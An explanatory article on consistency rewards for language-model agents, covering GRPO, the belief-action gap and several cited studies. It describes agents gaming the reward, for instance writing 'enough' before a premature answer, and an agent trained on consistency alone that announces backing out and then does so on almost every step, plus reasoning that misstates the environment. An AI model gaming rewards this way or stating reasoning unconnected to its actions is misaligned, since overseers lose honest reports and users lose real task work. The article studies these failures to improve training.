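# Consistency rewards for language-model agents, and the risk of reinforcing consistent but wrong behaviour

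## Rewarding an agent for acting on what it says it believes

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in turns, choosing an action and reading the result until the task ends. Such agents browse shopping sites, move through simulated houses, and search for documents to answer questions. Before each action, many also write a few lines about their situation, such as where things are, what they have found, and whether they know enough to finish. Those lines are the agent's stated belief, but its next action may not agree with them. For example, an agent can write that it lacks the evidence to answer a question and then answer it anyway.

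A consistency reward gives an agent extra credit during training whenever its action follows from the belief it has just stated. But the stated belief may be false, in which case the reward trains the agent to follow a false belief more faithfully. Some designers therefore give this credit only when the attempt succeeds, a rule called a "success gate".

Here, a "belief" is only a piece of text that the agent states, and the model's internal activations may encode something else. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the two separately in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*.

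### The agent's turn

The habit of writing before acting goes back to *ReAct* (2022), a prompting method in which a model mixes written thoughts with actions. *ReAct* defines a thought as something that does not affect the external environment, so it produces no observation. A false thought therefore has no immediate consequence, because the environment responds only to the action that follows.

A turn then consists of an observation, a stated belief and an action. Suppose, as an invented example, that the agent must name the city where the engineer of a certain bridge was born. It can search, which returns a passage, or answer, which ends the attempt. On the first turn it has only the question, writes "not enough", and searches. The passage gives the engineer's name and the location of her office, Leeds, but not her birthplace, which is York. On the second turn the agent again writes whether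 it knows enough, then searches or answers. Any answer at this point is premature, even York, because the evidence collected so far does not settle the question. The example follows the set-up in *MetaRAG* by Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), except that they measure the belief by the model's odds of replying "Yes" or "No" to a separate question.

Having the model state its belief before it acts does not guarantee that the action is based on that belief. When the model produces the action, its context also includes the question and every earlier passage, and it may base the action on those instead.

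### Training on the outcome

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. A rule turns each attempt into a number, called the reward, and training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more probable and the text of low-scoring attempts less probable. An outcome reward depends only on whether the finished task succeeded. For the bridge question, it is 1 for "York" and 0 for anything else. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as typical, with zero reward for all the intermediate steps and one number at the end.

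A reward of 1 means little without something to compare it with, since on an easy question every attempt earns it. The quantity that drives the update is the advantage, which is how much better an attempt scored than its baseline. An older method, PPO, trains a second network (a critic) to supply the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the critic. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same question, and the group's own average serves as the baseline:

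$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $A_i$ is its advantage. Every token (word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in attempt $i$ receives the same $A_i$. Dropping the critic also saves computation. *DeepDiver* (2025) uses GRPO to train an agent that searches the open web.

Take four attempts at the bridge question. The mean reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation.

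| Attempt | What the agent did | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Searched twice, found the birthplace, answered York | 1 | +1 |
| B | Searched once, wrote "not enough", answered Leeds | 0 | −1 |
| C | Searched once, wrote "not enough", guessed York | 1 | +1 |
| D | Kept searching until the turns ran out | 0 | −1 |

Dividing by the standard deviation has a side effect. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, it favours questions on which the attempts hardly differ in correctness: the deviation is small there, so the advantage comes out large. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.6, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.4. That is welcome if the lone success found the right document. If it was a guess like attempt C, the guess gets the biggest push in the batch. (Some researchers propose leaving the division out, at the price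 of learning less from rare successes on hard questions.)

### What the outcome reward misses

Training treats attempts A and C the same, although A found the answer and C was lucky. It encourages the sensible search at the start of A but discourages the same search at the start of D.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second problem with a game in which an agent lifts cups to find a red cylinder. In two attempts, the agent lifts cups 1 and 3, leaving cups 2 and 4. It then guesses right in one attempt and wrong in the other. GRPO gives the same two lifts opposite credit, although the attempts differ only in a lucky or unlucky guess made afterwards. This luck partly averages out over many attempts, so GRPO can still learn, but in longer tasks more turns share the same credit.

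Before there were many agents to train, researchers already knew that a model can reach a correct answer through incorrect reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that step-by-step feedback on mathematics clearly beat feedback on the final answer. It identified the main weakness of final-answer checking as accepting solutions with incorrect reasoning, but cautioned that its own test set, MATH, probably exaggerates this weakness. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) found that outcome feedback needs fewer labels if the only goal is few wrong final answers, but that feedback on the steps helps if the reasoning itself has to be sound, for instance because a user must see the sources to rely on the answer.

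An outcome reward also doesn't measure whether the written reasoning had anything to do with the action. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen models to write their thoughts and then act in four environments: a choice between two slot-machine arms, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a walk across slippery ice, and a simulated shop. The rewards reflected task success, apart from a small penalty for output in the wrong format. In Sokoban, the reasoning shrank from about 307 tokens per response to about 90 over 200 training steps. It also seemed to be of little use there. A version trained without reasoning solved 20.7% of the standard puzzles, against 21.5% with it, and did better when the puzzles used unfamiliar symbols (26.2% against 18.8%). Reasoning did help in the one-turn slot-machine task.

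The reasoning that remained could be false. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto fixed targets. In one attempt, the agent wrote that it had reached the target when it had not, and that it now needed to push the target. Two turns later the box was in place and the attempt earned +1.0. Wang and colleagues conclude that rewards for success alone produce "hallucinated reasoning" at odds with the state of the environment. Their evidence for this claim is a handful of transcripts from small models. They don't count how often it happens, and they presume that the sparse, delayed reward is the cause. *RAGEN-2*, a follow-up by Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), measured a related problem by testing whether a piece of reasoning could be matched to its prompt. Training sometimes led to reasoning that looked varied but would have suited any prompt, which they call template collapse. A measure of how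 far reasoning depends on its prompt correlated with final performance at +0.39, while the usual measures of variety correlated slightly negatively. This measure doesn't show whether the agent's actions depend on its reasoning.

The general remedy is a process reward, which rewards intermediate steps. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version for GRPO that scores each step, normalises the scores across the group, and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onward. In its experiments with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this version outperformed GRPO that rewarded only outcomes. But the method needs a way to score each step. For PRM800K, a well-known dataset of mathematical solutions, people annotated every step by hand, and *DeepSeekMath* reports that roughly 20% of those annotations are wrong.

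A consistency reward is a process reward that avoids most of this expense because it compares the agent's action with the agent's own stated belief. In the bridge example, the simplest rule gives a turn one point if the agent writes "enough" and answers, or writes "not enough" and searches, and zero otherwise. Applying this rule doesn't require knowing where the engineer was born, so the rule can't detect a false belief.

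### Four cases

Turns can be classified by whether the stated belief was right, given the evidence at that moment, and whether the action followed that belief. A belief is right if the evidence supports it, regardless of whether it matches the final answer. For example, if an agent says "enough, she was born in York" after one search, its belief is unsupported even though York is correct.

| | Action follows the belief | Action goes against the belief |
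|---|---|---|
| **Belief right** | Writes "not enough", searches again | Writes "not enough", answers Leeds |
| **Belief wrong** | Writes "enough, it is Leeds", answers Leeds | Writes "enough, it is Leeds", searches again, finds York |

When the belief is right and the action follows it, the consistency reward pays for good conduct, and little more needs saying.

A consistency reward is meant for the case where the agent's belief is right but the agent doesn't act on it. If the agent has already noticed that the evidence is thin, rewarding it for acting on that belief turns a premature answer into a second search. (The opposite error, writing "enough" and searching again when the birthplace is already on the page, only wastes a search.) Premature answers of this kind are common for some agents and rare for others. Sin and colleagues tested three vision-language models on three benchmarks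 before any training. When the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own belief line still named several possible answers, the agents answered anyway on between 3% and 68% of turns. A consistency reward has a great deal to correct at the top of that range and almost nothing at the bottom. Okcu and colleagues give three examples from a grid world in which the model correctly reports that a wall blocks a direction and still moves that way, but these examples don't show how often that happens.

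The agent can also earn the reward in an unintended way. Because the rule rewards agreement, an agent that will answer on the second turn regardless can earn the reward by writing "enough" first. This moves it from the top right of the table to the bottom left and raises its consistency score.

The reward does harm when the agent follows a wrong belief. An agent that mistakes the office address for a birthplace, says so, and answers Leeds receives the full consistency reward. When the task also fails, the attempt is consistent but wrong. In a longer task, an agent can stay in this state for many turns. *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that believes a key is in a box, opens the box, and finds it empty. Because the agent never revises its belief, it keeps inspecting the box, and each inspection is consistent with that belief.

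An agent with a wrong belief can still complete the task, though. In the Sokoban attempt above, the agent misunderstood the game, but its moves matched the directions it wrote on all three turns, and it won. An extra reward for consistency would have reinforced that attempt, even if the reward were limited to successful attempts.

An agent may also state a wrong belief and not act on it. Suppose it writes "enough, it is Leeds" but searches once more, and the new passage shows that the answer is York. A plain consistency rule gives no reward for that search, even though it was the most useful action of the attempt. The harm depends on how the agent adapts. It might learn to write "not enough" before such a search, which would improve its stated belief, or it might learn to stop checking once it has written "enough", which would remove a safeguard against its own mistakes.

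The sorting depends on a rule linking each belief to the action it calls for. In the bridge example, the rule is to answer if and only if the evidence suffices. In a grid world, knowing where the walls are is not enough to determine where to go, so calling a move inconsistent also requires knowing the agent's goal. Okcu and colleagues therefore separate beliefs about the state from preferences over outcomes, and both from the mechanism that turns them into an action.

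### Three things with the name "consistency"

In all of the above, consistency means that an action matches the belief stated before it. Papers on training agents also use the word for two other relations, and a high score on one of the three is weak evidence of a high score on the others.

Tang and colleagues use "consistency" to mean agreement between a belief and later observations. Their agent fills in a list of yes-or-no statements about its surroundings, and the reward for each turn is the share of checkable statements that the next observation confirms. Statements that cannot be checked yet are kept in a buffer until they can be. Opening the box is consistent with believing that the key is inside, but finding the box empty shows that the belief was false. The problem reported in *RAGEN* is also a mismatch between the agent's reasoning and its environment, so a reward for following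 stated beliefs would not obviously fix it.

The other relation, often called self-consistency, is agreement among several sampled answers to the same question, and it involves no belief or action. One samples many answers and takes the most frequent. *DeepSeekMath* found that its reinforcement learning made this majority answer more accurate but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct, and suggested that training had made the model more reliable at giving answers it could already produce.

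An agent could make eight attempts at the bridge question, write "enough, it is Leeds" in every one, and give the wrong answer, Leeds, every time. Its actions would match its stated beliefs, and its answers would match one another. Of the three checks, only comparing its beliefs with later observations could reveal the error, but there would be no later observations because answering ends the attempt.

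## Measuring whether an agent acts on its beliefs

A consistency reward can correct only the failures in which an agent acts against a correct belief, so a designer needs to measure how common those failures are before adding the reward. This measurement is worth repeating after training, because training may change both what the agent writes and what it does.

Testing whether an agent acts on its beliefs requires measuring the true state of the task, the agent's belief about it, and the action that would follow from that belief. The last is the hardest to measure because it depends on the agent's goals. An agent that writes that it has "not enough" information and answers anyway may be ignoring its belief, or it may consider a wrong answer no worse than a long search.

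### The belief–action gap in a grid world

Okcu and colleagues tested an agent in an environment where they knew the true state and the best move at every step. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid drawn in text. At each step it saw the whole grid, reasoned in writing, and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers collected 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions. For comparison, they also made the model choose a move before it had written any reasoning.

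The agent's beliefs are decoded from the model's internal activations rather than taken from the agent's own statements. Small classifiers called probes use these activations to predict the agent's position, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. Together the probes give a probability $\hat q(s)$ for each possible state $s$.

They inferred the agent's values from its choices, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. Write $T(s,a)$ for the state that action $a$ leads to from state $s$. The method gives every state a score $g$ and assumes that the agent tends to move toward states with high scores:

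$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{g(T(s,a))}}{\sum_{a'} e^{g(T(s,a'))}}$$

It then adjusts the scores until the moves that the agent really made become as probable as possible.

With a belief and a set of values, one can calculate what a move costs. The regret of action $a$ in a known state is the score of the best reachable state minus the score of the state that $a$ leads to. Since the agent may be unsure of its state, Okcu and colleagues average this regret over the decoded belief. The result is the expected regret $\Delta$, which splits exactly into two parts, $\Delta = R + I$:

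$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\Big[\max_{a'} g(T(s,a'))\Big] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]$$

$R$ is the belief–action gap, the value the agent loses by not taking the best single action under its own belief. $I$ is the value of perfect information, the extra value the agent could gain only by learning its true state before choosing. In an example the researchers constructed, the agent believes it could be in any of nine positions, and it moves right. That move is worth 2.47 on average over the nine, while moving up is worth 3.95. An agent that knew its position could get 5.34. So $R$ is 1.48, $I$ is 1.39, and the expected regret is 2.87.

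Neither $R$ nor $I$ detects a false belief. An agent that is certain of the wrong position and picks the best move for that position has $R = 0$ and $I = 0$, even if the move takes it into a wall. Detecting the error requires comparing the agent's belief with the true state.

Averaged over all 3,194 decisions, the results were:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret $\Delta$ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
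| Belief–action gap $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning made the agent's moves more consistent with its decoded belief, so $R$ fell, but the decoded belief became less sharp. In states absent from the probes' training data, the position probe identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. Knowing the state would have helped the agent more after reasoning, so $I$ rose and cancelled about half of the improvement in $R$. Reasoning doesn't seem to have worked by giving the agent a clearer picture of where it was.

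Both halves of this result should be treated with caution. The whole grid is in the prompt, so the agent need not be uncertain about its position, and the spread in the decoded belief may reflect the probe more than the agent. By the end of the reasoning, the activations may mostly encode the chosen move. When the researchers asked the model directly about adjacent walls in 15 states, it was right every time, while the probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. Okcu and colleagues excluded such answers from $R$ because a separate question can draw out information that the model did not use when it moved.

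The inferred values are a bigger problem. In states the value model had not seen, they predicted only 29.2% of the agent's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing among four moves would score 25%. They are also inferred from the same behaviour they are meant to judge. If the value model predicted every move, $R$ would be zero wherever the probes identified the state with certainty, so some of the measured gap may come from poor fit. Some of the fall in $R$ may also reflect the better fit after reasoning, particularly as the researchers fitted the two value models separately. Probe errors don't explain the fall, since $R$ still dropped from 0.514 to 0.288 on the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct, but the size of the fall is less certain than its direction.

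### Correct reasoning, greedy actions

Researchers can avoid having to infer an agent's values by telling it which rule to follow. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) did this with a multi-armed bandit, a game in which the agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each with an unknown average payout. A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) scores each button by its average payout so far plus a bonus for having been pressed rarely, then presses the highest-scoring one. The researchers told Gemma2 27B, an open-weight Google model, to write out the algorithm, compute the scores, and act on them. The model played 64 bandits for 50 steps each.

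They counted the written reasoning as correct when the model's scores and the true scores ranked the same button highest, which happened 87% of the time. After correct reasoning, the model pressed this top button only 21% of the time. It made the greedy choice, the best-scoring button among those it had already tried, 58% of the time (the paper's introduction says 64%). The greedy choice and the top button can differ only when the agent has never pressed the top button, so these are failures to try something new. When the researchers made the agent try every button at the start, the 27B model came close to UCB.

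Ordinary reinforcement learning on the payouts helped without a consistency reward, although this looks like an ideal case for one, since the belief is right and the action goes against it. Schmied and colleagues trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma2 on the game's own rewards, with a penalty for invalid output. Both models lost less payout relative to the best possible play, and the 2B model tried 12% more of the buttons. Adding a reward for pressing an untried button, which didn't involve comparing the action with the reasoning, raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

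Schmied and colleagues conclude that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing. Their main evidence is that the smaller models had lower losses and explored more after training, whereas the 87% figure comes from the untrained 27B model. A model can explore more without following its own calculations more often, so the direct test would be to count again, after training, how often models reason correctly but act against that reasoning.

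### Where the mismatch arises

Between observing and acting, an agent may form the wrong belief from the evidence, state something other than what guides its choice, or draw a bad conclusion from a good belief. Studies from 2026 locate the failure at different points, partly because they measure the agent's beliefs in different ways.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b in games with hidden information. In the simplest game, the model and an opponent repeatedly choose A or B, and the opponent plays each in fixed proportions that are hidden from the model. The prompt states the payoffs, so the best choice given any belief about the opponent can be calculated. They measured the model's belief both with probes and by asking it.

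They first found a gap between what the model observed and what it said it believed. In four of five comparisons, the probes recovered the hidden facts more accurately than the model's own answers did. In the grid world the answers were more accurate, perhaps because a model can read a wall's position from the prompt but has to infer an opponent's strategy. But the beliefs decoded by the probes became less accurate when the model had to combine several inferences, and over many rounds they responded too little to new evidence.

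The second failure was that the models often did not act on their beliefs. Playing the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. That figure counts tiny gains along with large ones, so the payoffs are more informative. Llama's payoff was only 34.4% of the way from random to optimal play, and playing the best reply to the belief decoded from its activations would have closed nearly all of the remaining gap. The same pattern held for the models' stated beliefs. Part of the cause was simply that the models favoured the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best reply, but gave B much less when B was best. The prompt also asked for only a single letter, so these models had no written reasoning to act on. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, the gap between belief and action was largely absent in games with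 two actions but present in games with three.

In most decisions nobody knows the agent's payoffs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that works without them. They gave models descriptions of patients from four diagnosis tasks. In one conversation the model stated the probability that the patient had the condition, and in another it chose to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. Suppose that a model states 30% for a hundred patients and diagnoses twenty of them. If those twenty turn out to be ill more often than the other eighty, its actions carried information that the stated probability left out. In symbols, with $a$ for the action, $\theta$ for the true condition and $p$ for the stated probability, an agent whose stated belief contains everything relevant that it acts on must satisfy

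$$a \perp \theta \mid p$$

which means that once $p$ is known, the action gives no further help in predicting the condition.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the action together. Adding the action reduced the squared error by about 15% on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. A second test checked whether actions shifted in a coherent direction as the stated probability rose. They clearly did in nine of the 16 combinations, and clearly did not in only one, Llama on the fever task.

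In Yamin and colleagues' study, the model's stated probability is less informative than its choice, which reflects something about the patient that the probability omits. A consistency reward that trains the model to choose in line with that probability could discard this information. It would be better to improve the stated probability.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) found that the weak step was the one from reasoning to conclusion. Wang wanted to study social simulations, where language models stand in for people, but these rarely have a correct action to compare with. He used poker as a substitute, while noting that it lacks persuasion and the formation of norms. When the models wrote their decision on a labelled line before acting, Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted it in 0.7% of cases, DeepSeek-Reasoner in 1.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 1.8%. For Haiku and Gemini,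 Wang also used a program to guess the decision from phrases in the free text. The apparent contradiction rates rose to 26% and 22%, mostly because the text mentioned several possible moves and the program picked the wrong one.

Wang then made the models write down their chance of winning, the price of staying in the hand as a share of the pot, and the prompt's rule for comparing the two, which was to raise if the chance exceeded the price by more than 0.05. In one hand, Haiku wrote a chance of 0.42 and a price of 0.167, restated the rule, and called instead of raising because the hand seemed marginal. It misapplied the rule like this in about 11% of decisions, against 3% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, and 99.5% of Haiku's misapplications erred toward caution. In a separate comparison, telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut the rate from 13.9% to 6.8%. The rule is simplified, though, so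 calling may sometimes have been better poker than raising.

These figures don't share a unit, so they can't be used to rank the models or the tasks. They suggest that the size of the mismatch depends heavily on how close the statement is to the action. An agent that has just written "call" almost always calls, so a reward for that step would correct very little. Mismatches are larger when the statement describes the world and the agent still has to work out what to do.

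### Changing the belief to see whether the action changes

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that the belief caused the action, since the agent may have settled on the action first and written a belief to suit it. Agents can also choose a good action without using the belief. In an experiment by Sobotka and colleagues, models had to work out which of two types of opponent they faced. The larger models chose the best reply most often in the version where the type was hardest to decode, possibly because they were choosing moves directly from the payoffs and the opponent's past moves.

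In the grid world, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. The preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In the 753 decisions where the model wrote an explicit conclusion, the preference had nearly always settled before the conclusion appeared, by a median of 523 tokens. Changes in the preferred move also did not usually follow a corrected belief. The model's answers about its surroundings went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of 682 changes.

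A stronger test is to change the text and see whether the action changes with it. Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one decision and attached reasoning from another that had led to a different move. The model then gave the move from the attached reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move only 0.13 to 0.17. In a second experiment, they added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was the correct move. The model switched to that move every time when its confidence in its eventual move was below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even when its confidence was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

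So the written reasoning influences the move. But the added sentence names a move, so the experiment tests whether the agent follows a stated conclusion. The transplanted reasoning may also contain statements about which way to go. The more relevant test for a consistency reward would change only the belief, not the evidence. In the bridge example, one would replace "not enough" with "enough" and see whether the agent stops searching.

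Sobotka and colleagues came closer to this by writing the decoded belief about the opponent into the prompt. The models' choices changed considerably, but their payoffs did not reliably improve. Pushing the activations toward a chosen belief had a weaker effect. In the repeated A-or-B games, it moved choices in the intended direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In the grid world, a targeted push produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. The models may still use what the probes decode, since the edits may have missed the place where they use it.

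The strong influence of text on an agent's actions is encouraging for consistency rewards, which work on the stated belief, but it also makes false statements more dangerous. When Okcu and colleagues told the model to disregard the transplanted reasoning, its move changed in only 5.8% of cases. An agent can easily pass an intervention test because it follows whatever text comes before the action, even if that text is wrong.

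### Reading the measurements by the four cases

For each turn, evaluators should first judge whether the evidence available to the agent supported its stated belief, and then whether its action followed that belief. They should also separate actions that contradict the belief into premature answers and needless searches, because premature answers do more harm. *PaperGuide* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes needless searching in agents that read scientific papers, but gives no count of it.

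A consistency reward can help if the failed attempts mostly contain right beliefs and contrary actions. If they mostly contain wrong beliefs that the agent followed, the reward doesn't address the cause of the failures, and a low $R$ is not reassuring. Turns with a wrong belief and a contrary action need to be counted separately, along with how often those attempts succeed. If they often succeed, the agent's actions are better than its statements, as in the diagnosis tasks, and forcing the two to agree could make the agent perform worse.

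After training, agreement alone can mislead. Suppose that an agent takes 100 turns before training and 100 after it, in two training runs with invented results:

| | Before training | After run 1 | After run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right belief, action follows it | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Right belief, action goes against it | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong belief, action follows it | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong belief, action goes against it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
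| Turns on which belief and action agree | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Turns with a right belief | 80 | 80 | 50 |

In run 1, the agent learned to search after writing "not enough". In run 2, it kept answering too early and learned to write "enough" first. Agreement rose from 60 to 90 in both runs, so a rise counts as an improvement only if the share of correct beliefs has not fallen.

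## Scoring the match between a stated belief and the next action

A researcher measuring a mismatch between belief and action can use slow methods such as probes, inferred values and repeated conversations. But a training reward must score every attempt, often many thousands of them, so the test has to be automatic and take little compute. If $b$ is what the agent writes before acting and $a$ is the action, a scorer is a function $c(b,a)$ whose value is high when the two agree.

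Most of the scorers below come from question answering, where $b$ is a passage of reasoning and $a$ is the final answer. They also apply to agents, since answering is an action an agent can take. But it is easier to check whether an argument for option C matches the answer "C" than whether a description of a room matches a step to the left.

### Matching words with a rule

The simplest scorer is a rule like the one for the bridge example, where the agent declares either "enough" or "not enough". If $d(b)$ is the action that the declaration calls for, then

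$$c(b,a)=\mathbf{1}[d(b)=a]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This rule costs almost nothing and cannot misread the agent, but the designer has to fix the possible declarations in advance.

Free text is harder. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Oracle*, trained a critic, a model that checks the next click or keystroke proposed by a computer-using agent. The critic writes a reason and then a verdict, yes or no. During ordinary GRPO training, its reason sometimes supported an action that its verdict then rejected. Their scorer counts the words in the reason that appear on a list of approving terms, such as "valid" and "relevant", and subtracts the number that appear on a list of disapproving terms, such as "incorrect" and "error":

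$$s = n^{+} - n^{-}$$

A positive $s$ means that the reason supports the action, and a negative $s$ means that it opposes it. If the counts tie, a separate language model, Qwen3-8B, classifies the reason instead. The score is 1 if the reason and the critic's verdict agree, and 0 if they don't. A critic that writes "the click is valid and relevant" and concludes "no" therefore scores 0. Running the extra model only on ties saves compute, but word counts are a crude measure. For example, the reason "this click corrects the earlier error" supports the click but contains the negative word "error".

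Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, use a graded rule. Their agent operates a phone from screenshots and writes a thought before each tap, swipe or typed text. Keywords in the thought reveal the intended action and sometimes its details, such as the text to type. The rule gives a score $s$ between −1 and 1, which is positive if the action carries out the intention, negative if it contradicts the intention, and about zero if the thought is too vague to tell. The reward for a step is

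$$r = 0.85\,R_{\text{match}} + 0.15\cdot\frac{s+1}{2}$$

where $R_{\text{match}}$ measures how close the action is to a reference action. Suppose the agent writes that it should go back and then taps a link. At $s=-1$ it gets nothing from the second term. A thought like "let me continue with the task" earns 0.075 whatever the agent does next, and a clear thought that the agent carries out earns up to 0.15, even if the action is wrong.

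### Asking a second model

A judge model can handle text that no word list anticipates. The judge reads the reasoning and reports which answer it supports, $J(b)$, and the score is again a comparison:

$$c(b,a)=\mathbf{1}[J(b)=a]$$

*CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions from law and medical exams, where several options can be correct. The judge, another copy of the same model, listed the options that the reasoning supported. The trained model incurred a penalty if this list differed from its final answer, or if the judge could find no clear verdicts on the options. For example, the penalty applies if the reasoning supports A and C but the answer is "A". The judge needs no knowledge of law, only the ability to understand sentences like "option B is invalid". As Lin and colleagues describe it, the penalty depends only on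 the match, so it doesn't apply to a wrong answer that follows from wrong reasoning. With the judge running, a training step took about 3.5 minutes instead of 2.

### How probable the reasoning makes the answer

A scorer can also avoid extracting anything from the text. It gives a language model the question and the reasoning and looks up the probability that the model assigns to the answer. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-CARE*, did this for questions about first-person videos of everyday tasks, in which a model has to pick the next step, such as turning off the tap. For an answer made of tokens $a_1,\dots,a_n$, the score is the average probability

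$$p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_{\phi}(a_i\mid x,b,a_{<i})$$

where $x$ is the question with its video and $a_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before $a_i$. The model $\pi_\phi$ that supplies the probabilities is a slowly changing copy of the model in training. Every ten steps, the copy keeps 99.5% of its own parameters and takes 0.5% from the model in training. This way the scorer benefits from what the model has learned about videos without following every fluctuation.

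Chen and colleagues cap $p$ at 0.95 so that near-certainty brings no extra reward. A correct attempt earns 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 if its $p$ is no more than 0.01 below the average for the correct attempts in its group. Suppose that three attempts at the bridge question correctly answer York, with $p$ at 0.93, 0.90 and 0.40. The third value is low because that attempt's reasoning mentions only Leeds. The average is 0.74, so the first two attempts earn 1.5 and the third earns 1. An attempt that answers Leeds earns nothing, however well its reasoning supports Leeds, because the formula multiplies the bonus by the accuracy of the answer.

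The method needs only one more pass over existing text. However, the scoring model also sees the question, so if the question is easy, it may give the right answer a high probability with any reasoning or none. Comparing attempts at the same question partly corrects for this, because the question helps them all equally.

### Finishing the reasoning again

If a piece of reasoning really settles the answer, then cutting it short and finishing it again should lead to the same answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, turned this into a reward for multiple-choice questions about images. They keep the first part of the reasoning, add slight noise to the image, and let the model finish several times. With $N$ new answers, of which $|\mathcal{A}|$ are different from one another, the extra reward is

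$$r_{\text{con}}=w\,\frac{N-|\mathcal{A}|}{N}$$

where $w$ sets its weight. Keeping about 80% of the reasoning and finishing it four times worked best. If the four answers are York, Leeds, London and Leeds, there are three different ones and the reward is $w/4$. If all four are York, it is $3w/4$. It is also $3w/4$ if all four are Leeds, because the reward is simply added to the reward for accuracy and does not depend on it.

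Wang and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that correct reasoning always leads to the correct answer, while incorrect reasoning leads to several different answers. That fits a model that is guessing, but not one with a firm misconception, such as mistaking an office address for a birthplace. In their algorithm as written, the set $\mathcal{A}$ also contains only the new answers. An attempt that answered York, but whose reasoning consistently leads to Leeds, would therefore get the full extra reward. Counting how many of the new answers match the original one would fix this.

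Although generating text is usually the slowest part of this kind of training, resampling regenerates only the last fifth of the reasoning, and Wang and colleagues call the extra computation negligible.

### What adding the score changed

Measuring what a consistency score contributes requires comparing two training runs that differ in little else. The comparisons below come closest to this, each with the result without the score first.

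| Scorer | Rewards wrong answers too? | Match between text and action | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lists (Wu and colleagues) | Yes | 90.51% → 99.59% | 66.12% → 65.31% |
| Graded keywords (Hu and colleagues) | Yes | 74.49% → 80.44% | Trap steps 78.58% → 80.21%; ordinary steps 66.35% → 65.62% |
| Judge model (Lin and colleagues) | Apparently | 75.3% → 91.6% | 61.1% → 59.3% |
| Likelihood (Chen and colleagues) | No | 70.0% → 82.4% | Hardest questions 51.3% → 53.4% |
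| Resampling (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | No direct comparison | With GRPO 63.6% → 64.5%; with RLOO 57.8% → 65.5% |

The match improved in every comparison, while task success usually moved by a point or two in either direction. For the two keyword scorers, the improvement in the match is partly circular, because the researchers measured it with the same rule they had trained on. For the critic, the 0.81-point change in success is only about six of the 738 test cases, and Wu and colleagues elsewhere report 68.02% for their finished critic, so the comparison may be weak evidence about accuracy either way.

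In the phone experiment, trap steps are those where the researchers hid or altered part of the screen or changed the instruction, so that the agent should back out or stop. With the consistency score, the agent succeeded on about eleven more of the 677 trap steps and about seven fewer of the 954 ordinary ones. Changing the score's weight had a much clearer effect. When consistency made up half of the total reward, success rose to 82.27% on trap steps and fell to 60.38% on ordinary ones. When it was the only reward, success on ordinary steps fell to 5.66%. The agent then picked the right type of action on 98% of trap steps and 6% of ordinary ones, which suggests that it had learned to say it would back out and then do so almost everywhere, so its actions could match its stated thoughts even when they were useless for the task.

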